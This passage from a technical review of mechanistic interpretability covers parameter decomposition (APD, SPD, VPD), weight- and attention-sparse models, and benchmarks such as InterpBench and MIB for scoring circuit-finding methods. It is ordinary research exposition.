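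The faithfulness loss is the squared gap between the sum of all the parts and the original weights. Faithfulness here concerns the weights, whereas elsewhere it concerns a circuit's behaviour. The minimality loss is the gap between the original model's output and the output with only the top k parts. A single part containing the entire network would bring both losses to zero, so the simplicity loss penalises the rank of each active part's matrices, which is the number of independent directions they act on. In practice APD penalises a smooth substitute for the rank, just as methods with learned gates penalise a smooth substitute for the number of open gates.

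Matching the output can also be too weak a requirement, because the parts may produce the same output through a computation different from the model's. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues therefore also made the parts reproduce some of the model's internal activations.

They tested APD on three toy models with known mechanisms. One stored more concepts than it had neurons, as in the example. Another computed more non-linear functions than it had neurons, and the third spread each function over several layers. APD recovered the correct parts in all three, with small errors.

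APD would be very hard to use on a language model. Splitting a model with 67 million weights into 10,000 parts would mean storing 670 billion numbers. A researcher also has to choose k in advance, and the method found the correct parts only within a narrow range of settings. It selects parts by gradient, so it can overlook an important part for the same reasons that attribution patching can.

### Learning which parts the model needs

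Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems with a method known as SPD. To save memory, they split each weight matrix into rank-one parts:

> W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

A rank-one part measures how far the incoming activations point in the direction v, then outputs a vector in the direction u, scaled by that amount. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, one part takes 3,840 numbers, while the full matrix takes 2.4 million. SPD can use more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can separate concepts that share neurons.

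SPD replaces the gradient estimates and the fixed k with a learned score, called causal importance. Small networks predict this score, g, for each part on each input. A score of 1 means that the model needs the part, and 0 means that it doesn't. SPD then multiplies each part by a mask:

> mask = g + (1 − g) × r

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with a score of 1 always keeps its full strength, while a part with a score of 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Training adjusts the parts and the scores so that the masked model gives the same output as the original. A penalty on the scores pushes them towards zero, so a part keeps a high score only if weakening it changes the output.

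In the three-concept example, with random masks on B and C, the output on (1, 0, 0) is ReLU(1, −0.5r_B, −0.5r_C). This equals (1, 0, 0) whatever the masks are, so both parts can have a score of zero. Halving A's part would reduce the first number to 0.25, so its score must be 1.

Weakening the unneeded parts by random amounts is a stricter test than removing them all at once. If one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but random weakening will often reduce one more than the other and so change the logit.

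The test still can't be used to find backups because, as with learned gates, the penalty favours keeping one of two redundant parts and scoring the other zero.

SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy models. It also succeeded on two harder models that Bushnaq and colleagues had found unmanageable with APD: a version of the superposition model with an extra middle layer, and a deeper version of the model that spreads functions over layers. Each rank-one part belongs to a single matrix, so someone still has to group the parts that make up a larger mechanism, which is easy when the mechanism is already known. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended SPD to small transformers.

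### A whole language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They split all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They allowed for 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. The model needs an average of 205 of these per token, or about 2%.

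The VPD method makes two main changes to SPD. It uses adversarial masks as well as random ones, and an optimiser chooses the adversarial masks to do as much damage as possible. It also adds a penalty that rises slightly faster than how often a part is needed, which encourages splitting a part that does two unrelated jobs.

The parts add up almost exactly to the original model. With all of them at full strength, the loss is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. Keeping only the parts with non-zero scores raises the loss to 2.94, which the original model had reached after 12% of its training. Random masks, which leave the other parts partly on, give a loss that the original model had reached after 27% of its training. By this measure, the 205 parts miss much of what the model does on a token.

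Decomposing the model also took a lot of compute. Based on the settings that Bushnaq and colleagues report, it required about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter of the 52 billion used to train the model. Each training step of the decomposition involved several passes to find damaging masks, and the network that predicts the scores is wider than the model itself. Researchers who apply VPD to a new model usually have to adjust six settings, three of them extensively.

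Splitting weights has an advantage over transcoders, because allowing more parts doesn't split concepts more finely. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts over an eightfold range, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available.

VPD can also find attention mechanisms that several heads share. In the second layer, one query part and one key part, each spanning several heads, together make tokens attend to the tokens just before them. Removing the interaction between these parts greatly weakened this attention in every head that had it. Attributing the behaviour to individual heads would have split this single mechanism among them.

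But VPD can only separate mechanisms that are in use at different times, because it splits the weights based on differences in when the model needs each part. According to a comment on the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer that are all active on every token.

### Six parts or 150?

Bushnaq and colleagues then looked for the parts that predict "her" after "The princess lost". The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They kept the decomposition fixed and learned new scores for this prediction alone, once with adversarial masks and once by removing everything outside the circuit.

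| How they chose the parts | Parts | Probability of "her" with only these parts | With adversarial masks on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the rest | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Some of the six parts carry the information that a princess is female to the word "lost", and others respond to the verb and promote pronouns. Together they can produce the answer "her", and leaving the other parts on at random strengths raises its probability to 0.969. But the six parts don't suppress other pathways that would predict different words, and an adversary can make the prediction fail by choosing which of the other parts to leave on. A researcher who ran only the first two tests would miss this failure and conclude that the six parts explain the answer.

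The team wrote in the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this casts some doubt on circuits found by other methods. The criticism applies most directly to learned masks and to circuits judged by a single ablation of everything else. It doesn't show that the six parts are unimportant, since removing one of the parts that carry the female information, for example, changes the full model's top prediction to "his".

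The adversarial test can also be too strict. Suppose 1,000 unused parts each add or subtract 0.01 at random. Together they typically shift the output by about 0.3. An adversary that keeps only the 500 positive ones shifts it by 5, although no ordinary use of the model would do this. Bushnaq and colleagues limit the problem by making the adversary use the same settings for a whole batch of text, so that it has to find systematic faults. They don't know how much robustness is enough. Their own decomposition withstands about 20 steps of adversarial optimisation reasonably well, but by 160 steps the output no longer resembles the original at all.

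As a practical test, they edited one part by hand to make the model complete emoticons with a surprised face. Standard fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better. Fine-tuning on ten examples had fewer side effects in nearby text than the manual edit, but more elsewhere. They chose this task because a few parts seemed to deal only with emoticons, so other edits could be harder.

### Larger models

The team also wrote in the announcement that parameter decomposition was more or less ready for models that people care about. An independent test by Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) was less encouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, they applied VPD to one matrix in each of three models. They gave a judge model four passages in which a part was active and one from a different part, and had it pick the odd one out. Guessing gives a score of 0.20.

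| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Transcoder, treated as a decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

ASPD, Cao and colleagues' own method, trains the parts of a weight matrix to reproduce that matrix's output instead of the whole model's. The training signal therefore doesn't have to pass through all the later layers, which probably helps in deep models. ASPD also ties each part to a learned feature, and the part is active only when the feature is.

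The comparison may understate what VPD can do, since Cao and colleagues trained every method on 2 billion tokens, far fewer than the 13 billion used for the four-layer model. ASPD lacks much of what distinguished parameter decomposition. Its training doesn't require the parts to add up to the original weights, or the model to work when unneeded parts are partly on. On Qwen, the transcoder did about as well as ASPD, so learned features may account for much of ASPD's performance.

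Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 Small into 442,368 parts. In the name-completion task (IOI), they identified one query part and one key part in a head that helps later heads avoid the repeated name. Removing this pair from the weights largely suppressed the head's usual attention pattern.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) applies its method to models up to Qwen3.5-27B, the largest in this line of work. It rewrites each matrix as two steps joined by intermediate units, each with few incoming and outgoing connections. At equal fidelity, its circuits offer a better trade-off between size and quality than those from learned sparse replacements. Its goal is a compact circuit, which is less demanding than VPD's requirement that unneeded parts be removable in any combination. The largest complete language model decomposed with that stricter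 training is still the one with 67 million parameters.

### Training with mostly zero weights

A decomposition has to work with whatever mechanisms ordinary training has produced. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained models at OpenAI to have few connections. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels of the residual stream, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many channels.

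They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task they learned a set of gates, replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value, and looked for the smallest circuit that still did the task well. The circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so its parts were necessary as well as sufficient.

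The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing quote the model predicts. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the whole network, including the circuit's 9 edges, so a person could check them all. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many individual weights in such models have their own meaning.

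A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the tokens so far. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail to close long nested lists correctly, and it did. This successful prediction is much stronger evidence for their explanation than its fit to the examples they used to develop it.

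These were among the easiest cases, since the researchers chose three tasks that seemed simple. They spent about a day on each circuit. Their simplified account of the bracket task leaves out components that add more than 1,200 connections. They also tested sufficiency with only one kind of ablation, which doesn't rule out the problem that Bushnaq and colleagues found with the six-part circuit.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability, because current chips are built for dense matrices and the training method leaves many neurons unused. At a fixed size, sparser weights also make the model less capable. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improves both capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had not scaled beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits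 understandable. They consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way.

### Thinning out attention

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from an existing model and remove only links between tokens. In an ordinary attention head, every token gives at least a little weight to every earlier one. They add a gate to each of these links:

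> new weight = gate × ordinary attention weight

The gate is either 0 or 1, and the head's queries and keys determine the probability that it opens. Fine-tuning minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss below a target. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is under the target and eases when it is over.

| Model | Loss before | Loss after | Links still open |
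|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

This reduces capability far less than training with sparse weights does. OLMo's scores on a range of benchmarks stayed close to the original's, though the loss rose slightly in both GPT-2 and OLMo. The texts were short, at 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, so performance might drop more on tasks that need attention over long documents.

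Draye and colleagues then ranked components by activation patching and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the logit difference. The thinned models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer attention links. In one test, GPT-2 had to copy a letter from earlier in a sequence. The original needed 61 heads and the thinned version 9, most of which visibly attended to the letter they had to copy.

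Sparser attention also helps explain why heads attend where they do, which is the largest gap in attribution graphs. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", more than 40 heads in the original GPT-2 carried most of the influence of "large" on the answer "small", compared with five in the sparse version. With so few heads, it was possible to trace which features had set each head's queries and keys, and computing a graph took minutes instead of hours.

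### From a sparse model to an ordinary one

Parameter decomposition describes the weights of the model being studied, so if the parts pass the tests, the conclusions apply to that model. Sparse training produces a different model, and even light fine-tuning can change the mechanism. For example, a penalty on attention links favours dropping one of two redundant heads. The smaller circuit would then be correct for the sparse model but omit the original's backup head. The 9 heads in GPT-2's copying circuit are therefore enough for the task, but the original model may have used many more.

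Gao and colleagues found some indirect evidence that sparse and dense models work alike. Long nested lists caused errors in both the sparse model and dense models of similar ability. This would make sense if the dense models also average over brackets, although long lists could cause errors in models that count brackets in other ways.

They also connected the two kinds of model more directly, by training a sparse model alongside a fixed four-layer dense model. At every layer, small translation networks called bridges convert the activations of one model into those of the other. The combined system had to keep predicting text well when it switched between models partway through. They then changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar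 experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

The dense model therefore represents something close enough to the sparse model's signal for the bridges to translate between them. The two models might still compute that signal differently, since the bridges could connect matching results of different computations. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on a narrow set of important behaviours, such as deception or refusal, which would take much less compute than covering everything a large model does. A researcher could then use the sparse circuit to pick out candidate components in the dense model and check them by patching.

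## Tests on models whose mechanism is known

Patching can confirm that a component matters to an ordinary model, but it cannot show that a list of components is correct or complete, because nobody knows what mechanism the model learned. Researchers first compared methods against circuits worked out by hand, such as the 26 attention heads identified for name completion (IOI) in GPT-2 Small.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) checked how reliable that circuit is as a reference for scoring methods. They replaced each component's activation with its activation from another prompt and counted how often the answer changed. On average, it changed 2.8% of the time for components in the circuit and 0.9% for the rest, but some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Replacing the first MLP's activation changed the answer 99.9% of the time, yet the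 circuit leaves this MLP out because the people who found the circuit hadn't studied it. A method that correctly identified the MLP as important would therefore score lower for including it.

To check attributions more reliably, researchers need a model built around a mechanism they chose, or at least one containing a behaviour they put there.

| How researchers make the model | What counts as the correct answer | Main weakness |
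|---|---|---|
| Compile a program into weights | The components that carry out the program's steps | The weights look nothing like trained ones |
| Train a network to follow a given circuit | The components assigned to the circuit's steps | Other components may still contribute together |
| Train normally on a task with known structure | The parts the task seems to need | The network may solve the task another way |
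| Plant a behaviour in a model | The trigger and the response, but no list of components | Removing the behaviour doesn't prove the list is complete |

### Compiled programs

Tracr is a compiler that turns programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations match what attention heads and MLPs can do. One program computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". It marks each x with 1 and every other letter with 0, then averages the marks. For "axbx" the marks are 0, 1, 0, 1 and the outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5. An MLP can do the marking, and a head that attends equally to every token so far can do the averaging, so an attribution method should find those two components and their connections.

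The correct mechanism is known exactly, but the models are unrealistic. Gupta and colleagues point out that most of the models' weights and activations are zero and that no concepts are in superposition. This makes irrelevant components easy to recognise.

*NPEFF* (Matena and Raffel) uses a compiled model to test a method that looks for groups of weights instead of heads. For each input, the method calculates how strongly small changes to the weights would alter the model's predictions, then splits these sensitivities into a few patterns that recur across inputs. The patterns matched sub-steps of the compiled program, but separating sub-steps is probably harder in a trained model, where they can share weights.

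### Training a network to follow a circuit

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained by gradient descent to follow known circuits. Tracr programs supplied 85 of the circuits, and the other is a simplified version of the IOI circuit with three steps:

1. Find where a repeated name first appeared.
2. Look up the name at that position.
3. Raise the logits of all names except that one.

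Given the prompt "When Ann and Tom went out, Tom gave a book to", the first step outputs the position of the earlier "Tom" (word 4), the second outputs the name "Tom", and the third favours "Ann". Gupta and colleagues assigned each step to a whole layer of a transformer with six layers and four heads per layer.

Getting the right answer isn't enough to make the network use these steps, so training also swaps activations between prompts. Suppose the other prompt is "When Sue and Bob went out, Sue gave a book to". The program determines what each swap should do:

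| What the swap replaces | Effect in the program | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the first step | The position becomes word 2, so the program excludes "Ann" | The model answers "Tom" |
| Output of the second step | The program excludes "Sue" | The model no longer prefers "Ann" to "Tom" |
| Any component with no assigned step | None | The model still answers "Ann" |

An earlier training method used only swaps like those in the first two rows. Components outside the circuit still affected the output, so the circuit wasn't the whole mechanism. Gupta and colleagues added the swap in the last row and called the resulting method Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT). In the finished IOI model, swapping a component in the circuit changed the answer between 48% and 100% of the time, while swapping any other component changed it at most 0.1% of the time.

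Even this answer key can miss components, because the strict training swapped the unassigned components one at a time, and two that back each other up could both pass. Gupta and colleagues also replaced all the unassigned components at once with their average values. Accuracy then ranged from 63% to 100% in the 14 main models that classify. In the model that reports the fraction of x's, only 29% of the answers stayed within 0.1 of the original.

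If the unassigned components did nothing, averaging them should have changed little. Gupta and colleagues suggest that averaging so many components puts the model into unnatural states, but joint contributions from outside the circuit could also explain the drop. For 69 models they added later, they swapped a random half of the unassigned components at once to discourage backups.

In a model that compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets, half the components outside the circuit each changed at least 75% of the outputs when zeroed. A method that zeroes heads, like the Lasso approach of Bair and colleagues, could therefore give these components high scores, and the test would count those scores as errors even though they reflect a real effect.

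### Known tasks and planted behaviours

Researchers can know a network's task without knowing its mechanism. A network trained normally to report the fraction of x's could average a signal for x, or it could average a signal for every other letter and subtract the result from 1. The outputs would be identical, but the correct components could differ. This is less of a problem for the toy models on which parameter decomposition succeeded, because they are small and simple enough that researchers could work out what the parts should be.

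Researchers can plant a behaviour in a model without knowing which components produce it. They can then test a method by removing the components it selects and checking whether the behaviour disappears without other damage. COAR, the regression method of Shah and colleagues, passed such a test when zeroing the filters it selected disabled most of an image classifier's blue-square backdoor. But the experiment can't show whether those were all the filters involved.

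### How to score an answer

Suppose a model has six edges and the true circuit contains two of them. A method ranks the edges in this order: true, false, false, true, false, false. There are several ways to score it:

- Recall of the top two is 1/2, because one of the two true edges is among them.
- The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen true edge ranks above a randomly chosen false one. The higher true edge beats all four false edges and the other beats two, so the area is 6/8, or 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.
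- Structural distance counts the edges by which a proposed circuit differs from the true one. A circuit made of the top two edges misses one true edge and includes one false edge, so its distance is 2.

An empty circuit would also have a distance of 2, so a distance is hard to judge without knowing how many edges the true circuit has. The distance doesn't show which kind of error is more common, either. When Yin and colleagues tested EAP, EAP-IG and the linear version of CircuitLasso on InterpBench, missed edges made up 72% to 81% of the errors.

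The ROC area can be misleadingly high when the circuit is sparse. If a circuit contains ten of a model's 10,000 edges and a method ranks those ten in places 101 to 110, the area is 0.99, but a researcher who checked the top 100 edges would find none of the circuit.

These scores measure agreement with the known mechanism. Kramár and colleagues' verified recall and the error rates in *When Attribution Patching Lies* instead use the exact effect of patching each component as the truth, so they measure how well a shortcut reproduces exhaustive patching, which is slower. For two redundant heads, exhaustive patching and a perfect shortcut would both give an effect of zero, but an answer key based on the mechanism would list both heads.

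### Results on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main models by area under the ROC curve for edges. ACDC, which patches edges one at a time and deletes those that don't matter, did best overall. EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from it, and a version of Subnetwork Probing that learns a mask over edges was close behind. Learning a mask over whole components did worse, and plain EAP did worst. A randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen EAP score about 91% of the time.

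This ranking partly reflects how the researchers made the models. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in them, possibly because they had trained the models until every swap gave the required result. EAP depends on the gradient at a single point, while EAP-IG averages gradients over several points and can avoid the flat region. Tests on models with unusually high saturation will therefore tend to favour EAP-IG and ACDC over EAP.

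The answer key is also less detailed than the methods' scores. The methods score a head's queries, keys and values separately, but the training constrained only whole heads. Gupta and colleagues therefore count a head as found if a method selects any part of it, so the benchmark can't show whether the method selected the right part.

A method that fails on InterpBench's small models might still work on state-of-the-art ones, because it can fail for reasons that matter less elsewhere, such as tiny gradients. Gupta and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they describe InterpBench as a worst-case test, on the grounds that a method which fails on it won't work on state-of-the-art models. A method that succeeds on InterpBench may also fail on those models, since each InterpBench model implements only one short algorithm.

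The researchers found that SIIT models are more realistic than compiled ones. ACDC usually found circuits more easily in the compiled models. When the researchers removed what ACDC rejected at various thresholds, the resulting accuracies correlated at 0.80 between SIIT and normally trained models, compared with 0.57 between compiled and normally trained ones. This comparison covered only five tasks.

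### MIB and faithfulness at every size

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, includes one model with a known circuit and four ordinary models: GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are name completion, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions.

For the ordinary models, MIB measures faithfulness as Hanna and colleagues do, so a circuit that matches the full model scores 1. Instead of choosing one circuit size, it measures circuits with between 0.1% and 100% of the edges, plots faithfulness against size, and calculates two areas:

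> CPR = area under the faithfulness curve
>
> CMD = area between the faithfulness curve and 1

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well, so higher is better. CMD, the circuit-model distance, rewards circuits that behave like the full model, so lower is better. A simplified example with three sizes shows how they can disagree:

| Edges kept | Faithfulness, method P | Faithfulness, method Q |
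|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| All | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CPR | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| CMD | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Method P wins on CPR because its half-size circuit leaves out parts that work against the correct answer, while Method Q wins on CMD because its circuit matches the model. GIM, the modified gradient method of Edin and colleagues, did better than EAP-IG as measured by CPR.

The table below gives some of Mueller and colleagues' results. The known-circuit column shows the ROC area, where higher is better, and the other columns show CMD. UGS learns a mask over edges. Information flow routes compare each component's output with the next component's input, without any intervention.

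| Method | Known circuit (IOI) | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, blending prompts | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching of neurons | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
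| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

Exact edge patching gives the most faithful circuits on IOI in GPT-2 but scores worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they had to use fewer examples, since exact patching is slow, and because measuring edges separately may not predict the effect of ablating many together. The sign of the scores may also matter. Reversing a ranking with an area of 0.28 gives 0.72, about the same as the gradient methods, so exact patching may have separated the edges fairly well but put the circuit's edges at the wrong end of the ranking.

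Information flow routes, by contrast, do as well as one version of EAP-IG on the known circuit but produce much less faithful circuits in ordinary models. A good score on one kind of test therefore doesn't guarantee a good score on the other. However, there is only one known-circuit model here, and its results may be unusual. For example, EAP does well on it but does worst on InterpBench's main models.

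CMD also depends little on very sparse circuits. Half of the area comes from circuits with more than half the edges, and only 1% comes from those with less than 1%. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with 1% of the edges and everything with 2% would have a CMD of about 0.015. The best scores in the table are around that level, so we can't tell from them whether circuits with 1% of the edges work at all.

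For the larger models, Mueller and colleagues could run only the methods that needed less time and memory. They left out any method that took more than a week, and UGS needed more memory than an 80-gigabyte chip provides. In Llama-3.1 8B, EAP's CMD was 0.01 on name completion and arithmetic but 0.18 on the harder science questions.

MIB has another track for locating a variable inside a model, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. If a researcher has found where the model represents the carry, replacing its value with the one from 30 + 47, which has no carry in the units, should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama's best layer, this worked 65% of the time with directions trained for the purpose, 58% with selected entries of the residual stream and 55% with selected autoencoder features, so the features gave no advantage. But nobody knows that Llama carries digits in this way, so a low score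 may mean that the hypothesis is wrong. The test also compared features with entries of the residual stream, so it doesn't settle whether features are better than MLP neurons.

### The shared task and later work

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. Three teams submitted eight methods for finding circuits.

One team averaged the scores from three versions of EAP and a learned mask whose training started from the EAP-IG scores. On the private IOI test set, the combination had a CPR of 2.43 in GPT-2, where Mueller and colleagues had reported 1.89 for EAP-IG and 2.39 for exact edge patching. In Qwen, it had a CPR of 1.88, compared with their 1.73 for EAP-IG and 1.20 for exact edge patching. Combining methods can help because their errors partly cancel, but it takes the computing time of all of them.

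Another team improved the step that selects edges after scoring. They recalculated the EAP-IG scores on resampled data and dropped edges whose scores had inconsistent signs. They then reserved part of the circuit for edges with positive scores and chose the rest by absolute value. This gave some of the best CMD scores, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama the CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. A third team scored whole paths from input to output. This method's CMD on IOI was 0.02 in GPT-2 and 0.57 in Qwen.

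Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on the measure. They didn't compare running times. None of the submissions has a score on the known-circuit model, so the competition shows progress in building faithful circuits but not in recovering a known mechanism. MIB's private test set contains new names and objects, which makes it harder to fit a method to particular prompts. Researchers can still tune settings, such as the share of edges reserved for positive scores, to the same few tasks and models.

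*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses InterpBench in a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can go beyond finding the right components of a circuit and explain what each one does and how they work together.

### Interference weights in a one-layer model

InterpBench models have too few concepts to show superposition, which is why Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders on them. This omission is serious because superposition creates connections that the task doesn't need. In the example of three concepts that share two neurons, the combined weights WᵀW connect each concept to its own output with a weight of 1 and to each of the others with a weight of −0.5. The task needs only the weights of 1. The weights of −0.5 are a by-product of fitting three concepts into two neurons, and they halve both signals when A and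 B are both present.

Researchers at Anthropic call such by-products interference weights. They first studied them in a toy model where they knew which connections belonged to the intended circuit, and described the model on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. A connection's effect on the loss predicted whether it belonged to that circuit.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) applied this idea to a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on ordinary text and code. Nobody designed the model's mechanism, so there is no complete description of it to check results against. But the model is small enough to measure what individual connections do over the whole training set, which makes it a useful step between artificial models and natural ones.

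They wrote out the direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits. These came to 331 million "virtual weights", about 100 times the number of parameters. A virtual weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers ablate it, so a harmful weight has a negative value. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse:

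> effectiveness = ½ × average variance of the weight's contributions to the logits

The variance is weighted by the probability of each token. Suppose a weight adds 2 to one token's logit. If the token's probability is 0.3, the variance is 2² × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84 and the effectiveness is 0.42. If its probability is 0.001, the effectiveness is only 0.002. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if the rest of the model makes its target very unlikely.

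This happens when the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". On the direct path from "IN" to the logits, the largest weight promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight changes a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The most effective weights from "IN" are about a thousand times as effective. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size removes "utions" from the top of the list and puts "E" in second place.

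A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to whether it is helpful. For example, the largest weights from a feature for Chinese text promote pieces of Chinese characters, and they are helpful. Effectiveness is a more reliable guide, since the most effective weights are overwhelmingly helpful, though moderately effective ones are a mix of helpful and harmful. Because size is less reliable, a method that reads a circuit directly from large weights could include harmful connections.

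Removing interference doesn't make this model very sparse. Turner and colleagues found that removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Performance was much worse when they kept only 1%, which is about as many numbers as the original model has. Nearly half the weights in a random sample were helpful on average.

Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of the virtual weights provide 90% of the total helpfulness, and that 13.6% provide 99%. Even 2.4% is about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the model. These estimates come from ablating weights one at a time, so removing all the weights outside the chosen set together could do more damage than estimated. They think that better units, such as tokens grouped by language or part of speech, could make the description much sparser.

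## How sparse, stable and unique the answers are in ordinary models

Ordinary models have no known correct answer to check an attribution against, but researchers can still test the assumptions that attribution methods rely on. They can measure how effects are distributed across a model's components, and they can repeat a search with other prompts or settings and compare the results.

### A few large effects and a long tail

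A model can have a few large effects alongside many small ones that add up to more. Suppose 1,000 heads contribute to a task, and each head's effect is 10 points divided by its rank, so the largest contributes 10 points, the second 5 and the third 3.3. Only ten heads contribute a point or more, so a plot of the effects would look very sparse. But the effects add up to about 75 points, and most of that comes from the other 990 heads.

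| Heads kept | Smallest effect among them | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 13% |
| 10 | 1 point | 39% |
| 100 | 0.1 points | 69% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 points | 100% |

Real models seem to be somewhat like this. In 2025, Google DeepMind noted a long tail of components that each help slightly. Kramár and colleagues plotted the effects of individual nodes in four Pythia models on a logarithmic scale, which suits effects that differ by factors of thousands. Turner and colleagues' one-layer model also had a tail of slightly helpful connections. GPT-2 needed dozens of heads just to copy a letter.

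The tail of small effects barely interferes with a search for the largest ones. If a mask removes each head in the example with 2% probability, removals among the 990 smaller heads lower the score by about 0.9 points on average. This drop varies by only about 0.4 points from mask to mask, a tenth of the noise from testing on 100 questions.

The theory of compressed sensing is less reassuring, because it has to cover the worst case. Its standard guarantee allows an error proportional to

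> (sum of the effects outside the top k) / √k

For the top ten heads this is 45.6 / 3.16 = 14.4 points, before multiplying by a constant. The ten effects have a combined size (the square root of the sum of their squares) of 12.4 points, so the guarantee would allow an entirely wrong estimate. Sparse regression can work well on such a model, but the theorem no longer explains why.

The tail matters more when researchers want a complete account of a behaviour. In this example, a circuit made of the top ten heads would recover well under half of the score. The tail also makes the choice of where to cut off a circuit arbitrary, since the 100th and 101st heads differ by only a thousandth of a point.

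### Later layers that compensate

Self-repair, or the hydra effect, directly violates additivity. In McGrath and colleagues' experiments, it restored up to about 70% of the lost logit.

To see how this affects single ablations, suppose layer A adds 4 to the correct answer's logit, and layer B adds nothing unless A is missing, in which case it adds 2.8.

| Ablation | A adds | B adds | Change in the logit |
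|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 2.8 | −1.2 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | −4 |

Ablating one layer at a time understates A by 70% and misses B entirely. The separate effects add up to a fall of 1.2, while ablating both together causes a fall of 4. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical standards for the field, treats the hydra effect as a case of overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce the same result.

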